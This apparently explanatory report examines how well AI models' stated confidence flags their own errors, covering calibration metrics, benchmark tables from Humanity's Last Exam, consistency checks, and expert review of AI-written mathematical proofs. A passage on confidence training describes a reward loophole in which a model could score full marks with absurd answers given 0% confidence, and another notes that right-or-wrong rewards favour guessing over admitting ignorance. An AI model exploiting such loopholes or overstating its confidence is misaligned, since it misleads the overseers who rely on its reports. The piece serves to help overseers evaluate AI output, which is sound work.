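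To measure the study's second kind of confidence, the model compares pairs of questions and picks the one it is more confident about. A rating system like the one used in chess turns these choices into scores, which the researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. The scores rank the questions but don't show how many the model will get right. If a model's scores average about 0.5, it will look overconfident at 30% accuracy and underconfident at 80%, however well it recognises its errors. This could explain why the stronger models seemed underconfident only on this measure.

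The reported correlations don't settle the question either. They relate accuracy to the gap between the two kinds of confidence, not to confidence minus accuracy, and they are positive, so the gap was larger where models did better. The study also reports the same correlation of 0.775 and the same tiny p-value across languages and across models. That p-value is about right for 37 languages, but for six models it would be roughly 0.07. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* itself leaves open a purely statistical cause. As a better test, it proposes training models in different ways to see whether answering well and judging answers well always improve together.

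### Testing for a real loss of insight

Most of the evidence that models become more overconfident on harder tasks can be explained without any loss of insight. Confidence that falls more slowly than accuracy could produce the same pattern, and so could similar confidence from models of different ability. Chance variation is too small to explain the largest gaps. With 86 logic puzzles, it typically shifts accuracy by about 5 percentage points, while GPT-4o's accuracy was 57 points lower on the puzzles than on the reading questions.

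GPT-4o's results don't fit the simplest version of the derivation, because its mean confidence was higher on the puzzles than on the reading questions. If its average confidence in right answers and in wrong answers had each stayed the same, this would mean that GPT-4o was more confident when wrong than when right. Those averages may instead have shifted with the change of format, and mean confidence and accuracy alone can't show which happened.

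A fall in AUROC within a level of difficulty is the evidence that confidence has become less informative. At the hardest level in the table, the model gets 20% right and assigns 90% confidence to 48% of its answers. A second model could assign 90% just as often, but regardless of whether the answers are right. Its mean confidence and overconfidence would be the same as the first model's, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

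To recalibrate each model at that level, the tester replaces each stated confidence with the share of answers at that confidence that were right. For the first model, 90% becomes 33% and 60% becomes 8%. For the second, both become 20%. Both models are now perfectly calibrated, but only the first model's confidence helps a reviewer decide what to read first. Recalibration fixed the first model's whole problem, but it only hid the fact that the second model's confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5.2-Codex came close to the second case when Kaddour and colleagues recalibrated its estimates.

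A tester needs enough marked answers at each difficulty level to fit the correction on one half and check it on the other. The correction works if it closes the gap between confidence and accuracy on the second half. Confidence is still informative if the corrected values in that half vary and answers with higher values are right more often. Each level needs its own correction, because the first model's answers given with 90% confidence are right 95% of the time at the easiest level and 33% at the hardest.

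AUROC can also fall because questions at a harder level differ less in their chance of success. Suppose half the questions at a level have a 5% chance of success and the other half 15%, and that nothing can predict success beyond those chances. A forecaster who knew them exactly would still have an AUROC of only 0.64, so a fall to 0.64 would not be evidence of lost insight. A predictor fitted on marked answers from the same level can show whether more information was available.

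The same check applies to prompts meant to reduce overconfidence. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983), in *Categorical Confidence*, noted that few procedures for reducing overconfidence had worked on people. Those that did may have suggested to people how to change the numbers they gave without improving their sense of how much they knew.

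## Comparing larger and newer models

Newer models usually make fewer errors than older ones on the same questions. That alone improves most published confidence figures, even if the newer models are no better at recognising the errors they still make. The distinction matters to an overseer, who needs a newer model's confidence to help identify errors on the tasks where it is still often wrong.

### Model size in 2022

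Kadavath and colleagues compared language models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They tested them mainly on the multiple-choice part of BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, and measured confidence as the probability a model gave to each lettered option. Calibration improved with size in almost every case, and improved again when the prompt included a few solved examples. Across tasks, they found no noticeable relationship between accuracy and calibration error, which is some evidence that calibration didn't improve just because larger models got more questions right.

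But the good calibration depended on the format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A model only has to compare the options with each other to do well on a list, but an overseer needs to know whether one particular answer is right.

Kadavath and colleagues tested this more directly by having a model write an answer and then asking it whether the answer was true. Answers that the model rated more than 50% likely to be true were right much more often than its answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. They took this as a sign that as models get larger, they improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

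The gap between the accuracy of a model's approved answers and its overall accuracy can grow even if the model gets no better at checking. Suppose a model approves 70% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, whatever its size. With an overall accuracy of 5%, the model is right on 11% of the answers it approves, a gain of 6 points. With an overall accuracy of 40%, it is right on 61% of them, a gain of 21 points.

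The Brier score can mislead in the opposite direction. A model that is right 2% of the time and always gives 2% confidence scores 0.02, while one that is right 40% of the time and always gives 40% confidence scores 0.24, which is worse. In both cases, the model's confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. On a set of programming problems, the small models almost always failed, which made a good Brier score easy to get, and the scores did not improve with size.

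In the same study, models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models, which makes any comparison by size harder to interpret. Larger models' errors seem to be more plausible, so a larger model has more trouble checking its own answers.

### How post-training changes confidence

Those models had mostly just learned to predict text. Developers usually then post-train such models by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a checker marks as right. Kadavath and colleagues also found that the probabilities of a model trained on human preferences looked badly miscalibrated. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed a similar loss of calibration in a much larger model. On part of the MMLU exam, its calibration error rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards.

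A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and a model has two possible answers with a 60% and a 40% chance of being right. If it gives the first with probability $x$, its expected reward is

$$0.6x + 0.4(1-x),$$

which is highest at $x = 1$. The reward therefore pushes the output probability towards 100%, although the chance of being right is still 60%.

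In practice, developers often add a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving too far from the original model. If $\pi_0(a)$ is the original probability of answer $a$ and $r(a)$ is its expected reward, the best policy is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

If the original probabilities were calibrated, $r(a)$ equals $\pi_0(a)$. With two options and $\beta = 1/3$, an original probability of 60% becomes 73%, and one of 80% becomes 96%. The model becomes overconfident, but its confidence scores stay in the same order, so its AUROC does not change.

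Adjusting the temperature can undo most of this distortion. Dividing the log-probabilities by a temperature of 2.5 and rescaling them turns the 73% back into 60% and the 96% into 78%. Kadavath and colleagues found that this temperature largely corrected their model's calibration on three different evaluations. They warn that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that temperature can't correct. For example, if training pushed every answer to a probability of 100%, rescaling couldn't recover which answers the model had been more confident in.

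Stated confidence can become miscalibrated more easily. A right-or-wrong reward doesn't depend on the stated number, so nothing in the training keeps that number close to the model's accuracy. If a refusal earns the same zero as a wrong answer, guessing always earns at least as much as admitting ignorance.

Developers can counter this by scoring the confidence too, as *CALIBER* does. Under its squared-error reward, a model that states its true chance of being right, $q$, earns $1 - q(1-q)$ on average. On its own, this reward has a loophole. It reaches its maximum of 1 when $q = 0$, so a model could earn full marks by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Adding one point for a right answer closes the loophole, because the total becomes

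$$1 + q - q(1-q) = 1 + q^2,$$

which rises with $q$. Since *CALIBER*'s training improved calibration more reliably than AUROC, a newer model with better calibration may simply have had better confidence training, without having become much better at finding its errors.

### How Humanity's Last Exam works

The longest public series of confidence results on hard questions comes from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in January 2025. It has 2,500 questions, 41% of them in mathematics. The two organisations and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how they chose the questions in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

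Contributors first tried each question on several leading models. Short-answer questions passed only if the models failed them, and multiple-choice questions passed only if the models did no better on average than random guessing. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped the contributors improve these and narrowed them to 6,000, from which the organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set. The organisers later removed questions that were easy to look up. To find them, they flagged any question that a model answered correctly only with web search, then checked those by hand.

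This process also lets through questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that gives the true answer appears to have failed. According to AI World, reviewers were told to spend at most five minutes checking each explanation. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. These errors affect the most capable models most, because they find the true answer more often, and it can then be marked as a confident error.

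When Scale tests a model, the prompt asks for an explanation, then a short answer, then a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model, o3-mini, compares the answer with the key. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the public results table, gives each model's accuracy and, for most models, a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. This sorts answers into bins by confidence, as ordinary calibration error does, but squares the gap in each bin before averaging:

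$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\bigl(\text{conf}(b) - \text{acc}(b)\bigr)^2}.$$

Squaring gives more weight to large gaps. For the same bins, the RMS error is never smaller than the ordinary one.

### How higher accuracy lowers the error

The average of the gaps over all the answers is the model's overconfidence. Since the mean of a set of squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance,

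$$\text{RMS error}^2 = \text{overconfidence}^2 + \text{variance of the gaps between bins}.$$

The variance can't be negative, so the RMS error is at least as large as the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. If mean confidence is well above accuracy and doesn't change, each percentage point gained in accuracy lowers this minimum by one point.

In the copy of the table from 24 November 2026, the lowest entry has an accuracy of 2.72% and an error of 89, while the top entry has an accuracy of 54.80% and an error of 39. Two models with these accuracies that stated 93% confidence for every answer would have errors of about 90 and 38, close to the published figures, and both would have an AUROC of 0.5. The 50-point fall in error from the lowest entry to the top one could therefore come entirely from the 52-point rise in accuracy. The table doesn't include mean confidence or AUROC, so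 it can't be used to check this.

Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported the mean confidence of four OpenAI models in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* They also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that were easy for all four.

| Model | HLE accuracy | HLE confidence | HLE error | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 96.4% | 100% |
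| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 96.2% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 96.9% | 99% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 96.7% | 84% |

On HLE, the error for every model is slightly smaller than confidence minus accuracy, by up to 2.6 points. The formula makes that difference the minimum possible error, and rounding explains the discrepancy only for o3. Leaving the most confident few percent of answers out of the sum would have this effect. Whatever the cause, the minimum is reliable only to within about three points for these results.

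From o1 to o3, the error fell by 49 points, while accuracy rose by only 12, so most of the improvement came from lower confidence. For each 10-point fall in accuracy from GSM8K to HLE, mean confidence fell by about 4 points for o3 and 3 for o4-mini, the two newer models, but by less than 1 for o1 and o3-mini. A larger drop in confidence on harder tasks is useful to an overseer who wants to know which *kind* of task needs more review.

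o3's confidence is much less clearly useful for choosing which HLE answers to review. Han and colleagues plotted accuracy against confidence and saw no strong relationship. When they replaced each model's confidence with random numbers between 0 and 100, the error for o3's answers was 36, not significantly worse than the 34 from its own confidence. The older models did far worse than random numbers on this measure because they stated very high confidence in answers that were mostly wrong.

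Even if o3 had a lower calibration error than random numbers, that would not have shown that it recognises its mistakes. Han and colleagues point out that a model can lower its calibration error on HLE just by stating lower confidence.

Lower confidence also caused problems on easy questions. On GSM8K, o3's calibration error was 24, although its mean confidence was only 13 points below its accuracy. The rest of the error came from scattered low confidence scores, nearly all of which must have been for right answers. A review threshold would have sent many of these answers to experts for no benefit. Asking o3 to explain its confidence removed the scores below 50% and cut the error to 9, even though it still didn't give an explanation. So some of the apparent difference between models may come from how they respond to one prompt.

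### Similar accuracy with very different errors

Several rows of Scale's table can be identified by matching their accuracy and error to published results. The benchmark's own paper gives the figures for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, and AgentWiki's *Humanity's Last Exam* gives matching figures for Gemini 3 Pro. The last column below is the sum of accuracy and error, which is roughly the highest mean confidence the model can have had.

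| Entry | Accuracy | RMS error | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.72% | 89 | 92% |
| o3 | 20.32% | 34 | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.64% | 72 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 25.32% | 50 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.52% | 57 | 95% |
| Third-ranked entry | 46.44% | 51 | 97% |
| Second-ranked entry | 46.50% | 20 | 67% |
| Top entry | 54.80% | 39 | 94% |

These calibration errors don't fall steadily as accuracy rises. In the August 2025 version of the same table, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, GPT-5 ranked first, but o3 had the lowest error, at 34. By November 2026, the table listed calibration errors for twelve models more accurate than GPT-5. Eleven had errors between 38 and 57, and only the second-ranked model, at 20, had a lower error than o3.

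The second- and third-ranked entries are the most informative pair, because accuracy can't explain the difference between their errors. The second-ranked model's average stated confidence must have been less than 20 points above its accuracy, or below about 67%. But this doesn't show that its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones any better. A model with 46.5% accuracy and a stated confidence of 66.5% on every answer has an error of 20 and an AUROC of 0.5. Another with the same accuracy, but a stated confidence of 100% when right and 70% when wrong, has an error of 51 and an AUROC of 1. An overseer who picked the model with the lower error would get the one whose confidence can't help them choose which answers to review.

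(The second-ranked entry's margin of error, 2.00 points, is also slightly too wide for 2,500 questions. It fits about 2,390, so the score may leave out some answers.)

Calibration errors may also fall over time because of how HLE selected its questions. The selection used models available in 2024, so shared failures were bound to make GPT-4o and its contemporaries look overconfident. If newer models share fewer of those failures, they will look better calibrated on HLE even if their calibration on unselected questions is the same. This effect would be weaker if models' errors are becoming more alike.

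Developers of newer models could also have seen the questions, so the benchmark's paper lists models released after the test separately. A memorised answer raises accuracy and lowers the error just as a real improvement would. The organisers keep a private set of questions to detect memorisation, but Scale Labs reports no results on it.

### Comparing models at matched accuracy

A fairer test would compare AUROC on questions that are equally hard for each model. The tester could take questions already sorted into narrow difficulty levels and find the level at which each model gets about half right. The newer model would then face harder questions than the older one, ideally in the same subjects and format. Rating difficulty without using the tested models' answers avoids building their mistakes into the selection.

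If the newer model has the higher AUROC under these conditions, its confidence is more informative about its own errors than the older model's is. If the AUROCs are equal, the newer model makes fewer errors on a given set of questions but is no better at identifying the errors it does make. Measuring the difference reliably takes many questions. With 500 questions per model, half of them answered correctly, and an AUROC near 0.7, the 95% interval around the difference between two models is about ±0.065. A sample of that size is enough to distinguish an AUROC of 0.70 from 0.80, but not from 0.75.

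A newer model may be better than an older one at checking answers yet have the same AUROC on its own, because its errors may be harder to spot. Kadavath and colleagues' finding about smaller models' answers suggests testing this by having each model rate both its own answers and the other model's, with every answer presented as the user's so that ownership doesn't affect the ratings. If the newer model is better than the older one at rating the older model's answers, but no better at rating its own than the older model is at rating its own, its ability to check answers has improved only as fast as its errors have become harder to spot. An overseer who relies on the newer model's confidence in its own answers wouldn't benefit from that improvement, but might benefit from having the newer model check an older model's answers.

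A few published results come close to this test. In *CALIBER*, models with 7 and 30 billion parameters both answered about 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a hard set, correctly. Their AUROCs were almost the same before confidence training and rose by about the same amount after it, so the larger model was no better at recognising its errors. This comparison covers only one pair of models on short factual questions, and at 5% accuracy the AUROC depends on few correct answers.

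*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, in which models predicted their success on short Python tasks, covers more models. It found that newer and larger models were generally no better at separating the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, although Anthropic's Claude models did improve. All the models attempted the same tasks, so the comparison didn't hold accuracy constant, and a stronger model's failures may have been harder to predict.

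OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a more encouraging comparison, using refusals instead of stated confidence. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. If the newer model would also have got 24% right by answering everything, its refusals removed two right answers and 50 wrong ones per 100 questions. Refusing the same number of questions at random would have removed about twelve right answers. To get 22% right with random refusals, the model would have needed to get 46% right when answering everything.

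The newer model was therefore probably quite good at choosing which questions to decline. Declining sorts questions into only two groups, so it can't rank the 48% that the model answered, more than half of which it got wrong. SimpleQA tests recall of single facts, and a model may detect a missing date much more easily than a mistake in the middle of a long proof.

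## Testing confidence when nobody can check the answers

When a model tries to prove an open conjecture or forecast an event, nobody yet has a correct answer to compare with its own. To test whether the answers it gives with 90% confidence are still right 90% of the time on such tasks, an overseer can wait until the correct answers are known, have a computer check the reasoning, ask experts to judge a sample, or look for contradictions between answers. Research mathematics is a good place to compare these methods, because AI companies now produce hundreds of proofs and mathematicians have to decide which ones to believe.

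### Waiting for the answer

Testers can score a model's forecast once the outcome is known. If a model gives a 70% chance that a law will pass by June, they can score that estimate in July. The model can't have memorised the answer, because nobody knew it when the model made the forecast. ForecastBench, which Karger and colleagues launched in 2024, uses only questions whose answers are unknown when they are asked. Expert forecasters did better on it than the best model of the time.

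The delay before forecasts can be scored is a serious drawback, because a model may be several generations old by the time a two-year question resolves. A tester who wants results sooner has to ask about the near future, and good calibration on next month's events may not carry over to events five years away.

Scoring each question as soon as it resolves also introduces a bias. Suppose 100 questions ask whether an event will happen within two years. The model gives each event a 30% chance, and 30 of them happen, so it is perfectly calibrated. If they happen at a steady rate, 15 have happened after one year. Only those 15 questions have resolved, all as yes, so the model looks 70 points underconfident. To avoid this, the tester has to wait until each question's deadline to score it, even if the answer is known earlier.

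A quicker method is to use questions that somebody has already answered in private. The First Proof project does this with mathematicians' unpublished results. This provides an answer key within days, but only for problems that people can already solve, so it can't show whether confidence stays informative on problems that nobody can solve yet.

### Looking for contradictions

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed checking a model's judgements for contradictions when nobody knows the right answers, since two contradictory judgements can't both be right. They tested models on chess positions, forecasts and legal decisions, and found contradictions in all three. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations to equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get worse in some years, although a record can only improve or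 stay the same. A model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

For stated confidence, the simplest check uses a claim and its negation. Suppose a model gives 0.8 to a claim and 0.4 to its negation. If the true probability of the claim is $\pi$, the two errors satisfy

$$|0.8 - \pi| + |0.4 - (1-\pi)| \ge |0.8 + 0.4 - 1| = 0.2.$$

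At least one of the figures is therefore wrong by 10 points or more, although the check doesn't show which. Half the gap between the sum and 1, averaged over many claims, gives a minimum for the model's average error. A tester can compute this minimum at each level of difficulty. If it rises on harder tasks, the model's calibration on them is in doubt.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured contradictions by the profit a trader could make from them. Suppose a model gives a claim an 80% chance of being true and a 40% chance of being false. A trader could sell it two tickets, one for 80 cents that pays $1 if the claim is true and one for 40 cents that pays $1 if it is false. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever happens. Across the forecasters in the study, this kind of measure correlated with Brier scores calculated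 after the questions resolved. Consistency can therefore help compare forecasters before any answers are known. But the correlation may only mean that better models are both more consistent and more accurate. It doesn't show that a consistent answer to a particular hard question is likely to be right.

Passing the check is necessary for good confidence estimates but far from sufficient. Changing the 0.4 to 0.2 removes the contradiction, but the claim may still be false. A model that gives 50% to every claim and every negation never contradicts itself, and its AUROC is 0.5. Replacing each probability $p$ with $1-p$ in a model with an AUROC of 0.9 would lower the AUROC to 0.1, but the probabilities of each claim and its negation would still add up to 1.

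Stricter checks, such as requiring that "A and B" never be rated more likely than A alone, would catch the reversed model. But no set of logical checks can catch a model whose beliefs are perfectly consistent but false. In mathematics, a model could believe a false lemma and apply it correctly everywhere. An overseer can reasonably send contradictory answers to an expert, but has little reason to skip expert review of an answer just because it passed the checks.

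### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Agreement between different models can give an actual estimate of accuracy, if their errors are independent. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell described the approach in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014). Suppose three models answer the same yes-or-no questions, and model $i$ is right with probability $p_i$. Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

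$$a_{12} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad 2a_{12} - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1).$$

With three models, the agreement rates of the three pairs are enough to solve for each model's accuracy, provided that each model does better than chance. If every pair agrees on 68% of the questions, then each model's accuracy $p$ satisfies $(2p-1)^2 = 0.36$, so each is right 80% of the time. A tester could check a model's calibration at 90% confidence by applying this method to only the answers that the model gave with that confidence.

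The estimate is far too high when models make the same mistakes. Suppose a fifth of the questions mislead all three models into the same wrong answer, and on the rest each is right 90% of the time, independently. Their true accuracy is 72%, but each pair agrees on 85.6% of the questions, so the formula estimates their accuracy at 92%. A model with 92% confidence would look calibrated but be 20 points overconfident.

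Different models are likely to make the same mistakes on hard questions, and without an answer key nobody can measure how often they do. Agreement between models is therefore least trustworthy on the tasks where an overseer most needs a substitute for the key.

### What a formal proof leaves open

Lean can settle whether a proof is valid, because a computer checks every step. The remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the theorem it is supposed to represent. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains the main statements of 50 papers, translated into Lean by hand and reviewed. Several later audits with AI models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. For another seven papers, the audits found that the published statement itself was false without an added assumption, usually a trivial one. FormalConjectures, a public collection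 of 3,604 formal statements, had received 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026.

A long formal proof can still leave doubt about whether it proves the intended claim. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, which came with about 230,000 lines of Lean code. Mathematicians still disputed whether the formal statement accurately expressed the informal one.

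Formal checking is also one-sided as a test of confidence. A Lean proof shows that an answer is right, but the lack of one doesn't show that an answer is wrong. Perhaps nobody has tried to write one, or Lean may not yet include the background theory it needs. AUROC measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, so computing it requires answers known to be wrong as well as formally proved ones.

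### From 700 Erdős problems to 13 answers

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete record of such an effort. Thomas Bloom keeps an online database of the many conjectures left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025, the researchers ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that writes and checks proofs in ordinary language, on all 700 problems then marked as open. They used ordinary language partly because only a tiny proportion of research mathematics has been written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

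Aletheia's own verifier rated 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly narrowed these to 27 for closer study. Specialists then examined the 27 and consulted outside experts. The final grades cover 200 answers because the other 12 were too ambiguous to grade, for example where the question was open-ended.

| Final grade | Answers | Share of the 200 |
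|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Of these, answered the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two thirds of the answers that passed the system's own screening were wrong. Another 50 were valid proofs of something Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often because a loosely worded problem had a trivial reading. If those also count as failures, the failure rate rises to 93.5%. A tester has to decide what counts as correct before looking at the results, because a model's confidence that its proof is valid may be a poor guide to whether the proof answers the intended question.

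Of the 13 remaining answers, nine matched solutions already in the literature and four appeared to be new. The count of apparently new solutions had been as high as nine, but it fell as the researchers and outside experts found earlier solutions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs. The 13 include solutions that the system had only found in the literature, and some of the 700 problems were not really open.

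Expert graders did not always agree either. On one problem, four of five mathematicians accepted the original answer and the fifth rejected it. They disagreed over a step that Aletheia had justified by citing "standard comparison theorems", and an internal debate did not settle the matter.

The study reports the accuracy of the accepted answers but not how well the verifier separates right answers from wrong ones, because the mathematicians graded only answers the verifier had accepted. Suppose Aletheia also answered the other 488 problems and the verifier rejected those answers. If all of them were wrong, the verifier accepted every right answer and 22% of the wrong ones, for an AUROC of 0.89. If they were right as often as the accepted answers, the AUROC was 0.5. Grading a random 50 of the rejected answers would have narrowed this range. If none of the 50 were right, the AUROC would probably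 be at least 0.71.

Even the best case is compatible with the high share of errors, because an answer the verifier accepts is less likely to be right when fewer answers are right to begin with. In that case, 9% of all 700 answers were right, compared with 31.5% of the accepted ones. On easier problems, where 60% of answers are right, about 87% of the answers the same verifier accepted would be right. If an overseer learned to trust the verifier on the easier problems and kept trusting it on the harder ones, about two thirds of the answers they relied on there would be wrong.

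### First Proof

The first round of First Proof, in February 2026, had ten problems from mathematicians' own research, whose solutions they had not yet published. OpenAI posted attempts at all ten. By 20 February, it had given up on its proof for problem 2, which it had at first thought likely correct, but believed five others (4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct. Several more were still under review.

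One of the six favourable judgements (problem 2 and those five) proved wrong within a week. Six is too few to say much about the company's judgement, since the 95% interval for the share that are right runs from about 44% to 97%. These judgements also don't measure the model's own confidence, because OpenAI's staff formed them with help from outside experts. The staff had also suggested strategies to retry, asked the model to expand some proofs after expert feedback, and in some cases picked the best of several attempts.

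Google DeepMind's Aletheia, by contrast, could decline to answer. According to the company's own account, *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026), the system returned no solution to four of the ten problems, either because it reported finding none or ran out of time. Liu notes that a majority of the assessors accepted its answers to the other six. An overseer would want this behaviour, although nobody can say whether any of the withheld attempts would have been right.

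However, the screening let through at least one wrong proof. Aletheia produced two proofs for problem 7, and *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) classifies one as valid and the other as invalid because of a well-hidden fatal error.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled second round. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems. Each problem had an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages, which another expert had checked in case the contributor had made a mistake. About 30 specialists then graded 39 AI solutions without knowing which system had written them. At least two referees read each solution, and the editors gave it a single verdict: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or rejection. A gap counted as minor only if the referee was so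 confident that a specialist could fix it that they saw no need to check the correction.

At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems, where a pass meant minor revisions or better. The referees repeatedly noticed that solutions explained routine steps in detail and rushed through the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. This matters for confidence as well as for grading, because detail in most of a proof is weak evidence about whether the step most likely to fail is correct.

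Before the test, contributors also screened the ten problems by trying them on several leading models, none of which solved any of them. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this screening can make models look more overconfident than they would on unscreened problems.

The best-performing system was ProofCouncil, in which one model writes a proof and a second model, the critic, looks for errors. The system counts a proof as finished only if a fresh copy of the critic, with no memory of earlier drafts, also accepts it. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) reports that six of the system's solutions passed, one needed major revisions, and the referees rejected two. Technical errors prevented the system from answering the last problem.

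The critic's decisions can serve as a simple confidence signal. It accepted a wrong proof of problem 8 and rejected every version of the proof of problem 3, which the referees passed. If its final decisions matched the referees' on the other seven problems, as the account suggests, it accepted five of the six good solutions and one of the three bad ones. That would give an AUROC of 0.75, though nine problems are far too few to estimate it precisely.

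On problem 10, the critic that had followed the earlier drafts accepted the flawed proof seven times, while a critic that hadn't seen those drafts rejected it every time. An overseer who relies on a model to review a long piece of work should therefore get at least one review from a copy that hasn't seen the earlier drafts.

The failure on problem 8 shows how much an answer key can help. Schmitt and colleagues gave the wrong proof to GPT-5.5 Pro, the model that had served as the critic. It partly identified the weak step but recommended only minor revisions. When given the human solution, it recommended major revisions, and when given the referees' reports, it agreed with high confidence that the central claim was unproved. So a critic's confidence when it has the answer key can't show how well it will perform without the key.

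Schmitt and colleagues also tried ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from researchers, who judged the results themselves. They received 21 replies. Five answers were complete solutions, two were promising but not fully verified, and eight contained useful partial progress. Four had no apparent errors but made little progress, and two solved an easier problem than the one intended. Complete solutions made up between 24% and 33% of the replies, depending on the two unverified answers. Across all 30 problems, the share could be anywhere from 17% to 53%, because nine replies are missing.

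### How OpenAI chose the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October 2026 release is much larger but harder to interpret. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model in an internal evaluation. Most of the published results came from one fixed procedure, which used on average as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Chip.pl's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026) reports that employees then selected the results they considered especially significant and grouped them into families. The 722 manuscripts make up 372 families.

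Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9%, but this isn't the model's success rate, because some correct results may have seemed too minor to publish and some published ones may be wrong. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to also release the problems the model failed to solve. The company says there are thousands of them. Without those failures, nobody can tell whether the model was less sure of the problems it failed than of those it appeared to solve.

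Choosing results for their significance can also raise the share of errors. Suppose a model produces a convincing but wrong proof for 3% of problems, famous or not. If it correctly solves 30% of ordinary problems, about one in eleven of its apparent solutions to them is wrong. If it correctly solves only 3% of famous problems, half of its apparent solutions to those are wrong. These percentages are invented, but the share of errors rises whenever correct solutions become rarer faster than convincing mistakes do.

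Three manuscripts were withdrawn and 14 revised in the first days. Together they make up 2.4% of the release, but that figure counts only the problems already found. Reports differ on who found the sign error behind the withdrawals. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats the company's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. If Infobae is right, the company missed the error both in its checks before publication and in its audit afterwards.

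A closer look at a few manuscripts gave a far worse figure. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVerify, a checking system in which one agent suggests possible errors and another tries to confirm them. Its developers ran it on 11 of OpenAI's preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its field. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, which human experts confirmed. But a mistake in a proof doesn't always make the theorem false, so some or all of the 11 results could still be true. The developers also chose which papers to check, so their result, like the 2.4% figure, can't be applied to the other manuscripts.

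Formal proofs cover about 42% of the main results. If the formal statements match the original ones, at least that share is correct, but the error rate among the rest is unknown. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but also expects some of the proofs to contain errors that may be serious. Coverage is also uneven. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, considered seven relevant, and found only one with a formal proof.

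### Asking experts to judge a random sample

An overseer who controlled such a release could learn much more from a small random sample than from hundreds of scattered checks. The model first states its confidence in every answer, and the overseer records it. The overseer then draws a random sample of the answers in which the model was about 90% confident and sends them to experts who don't see the stated confidence.

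Suppose experts judge 50 of these answers and find 35 correct. The observed accuracy is 70%, and a standard 95% interval for the true accuracy, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

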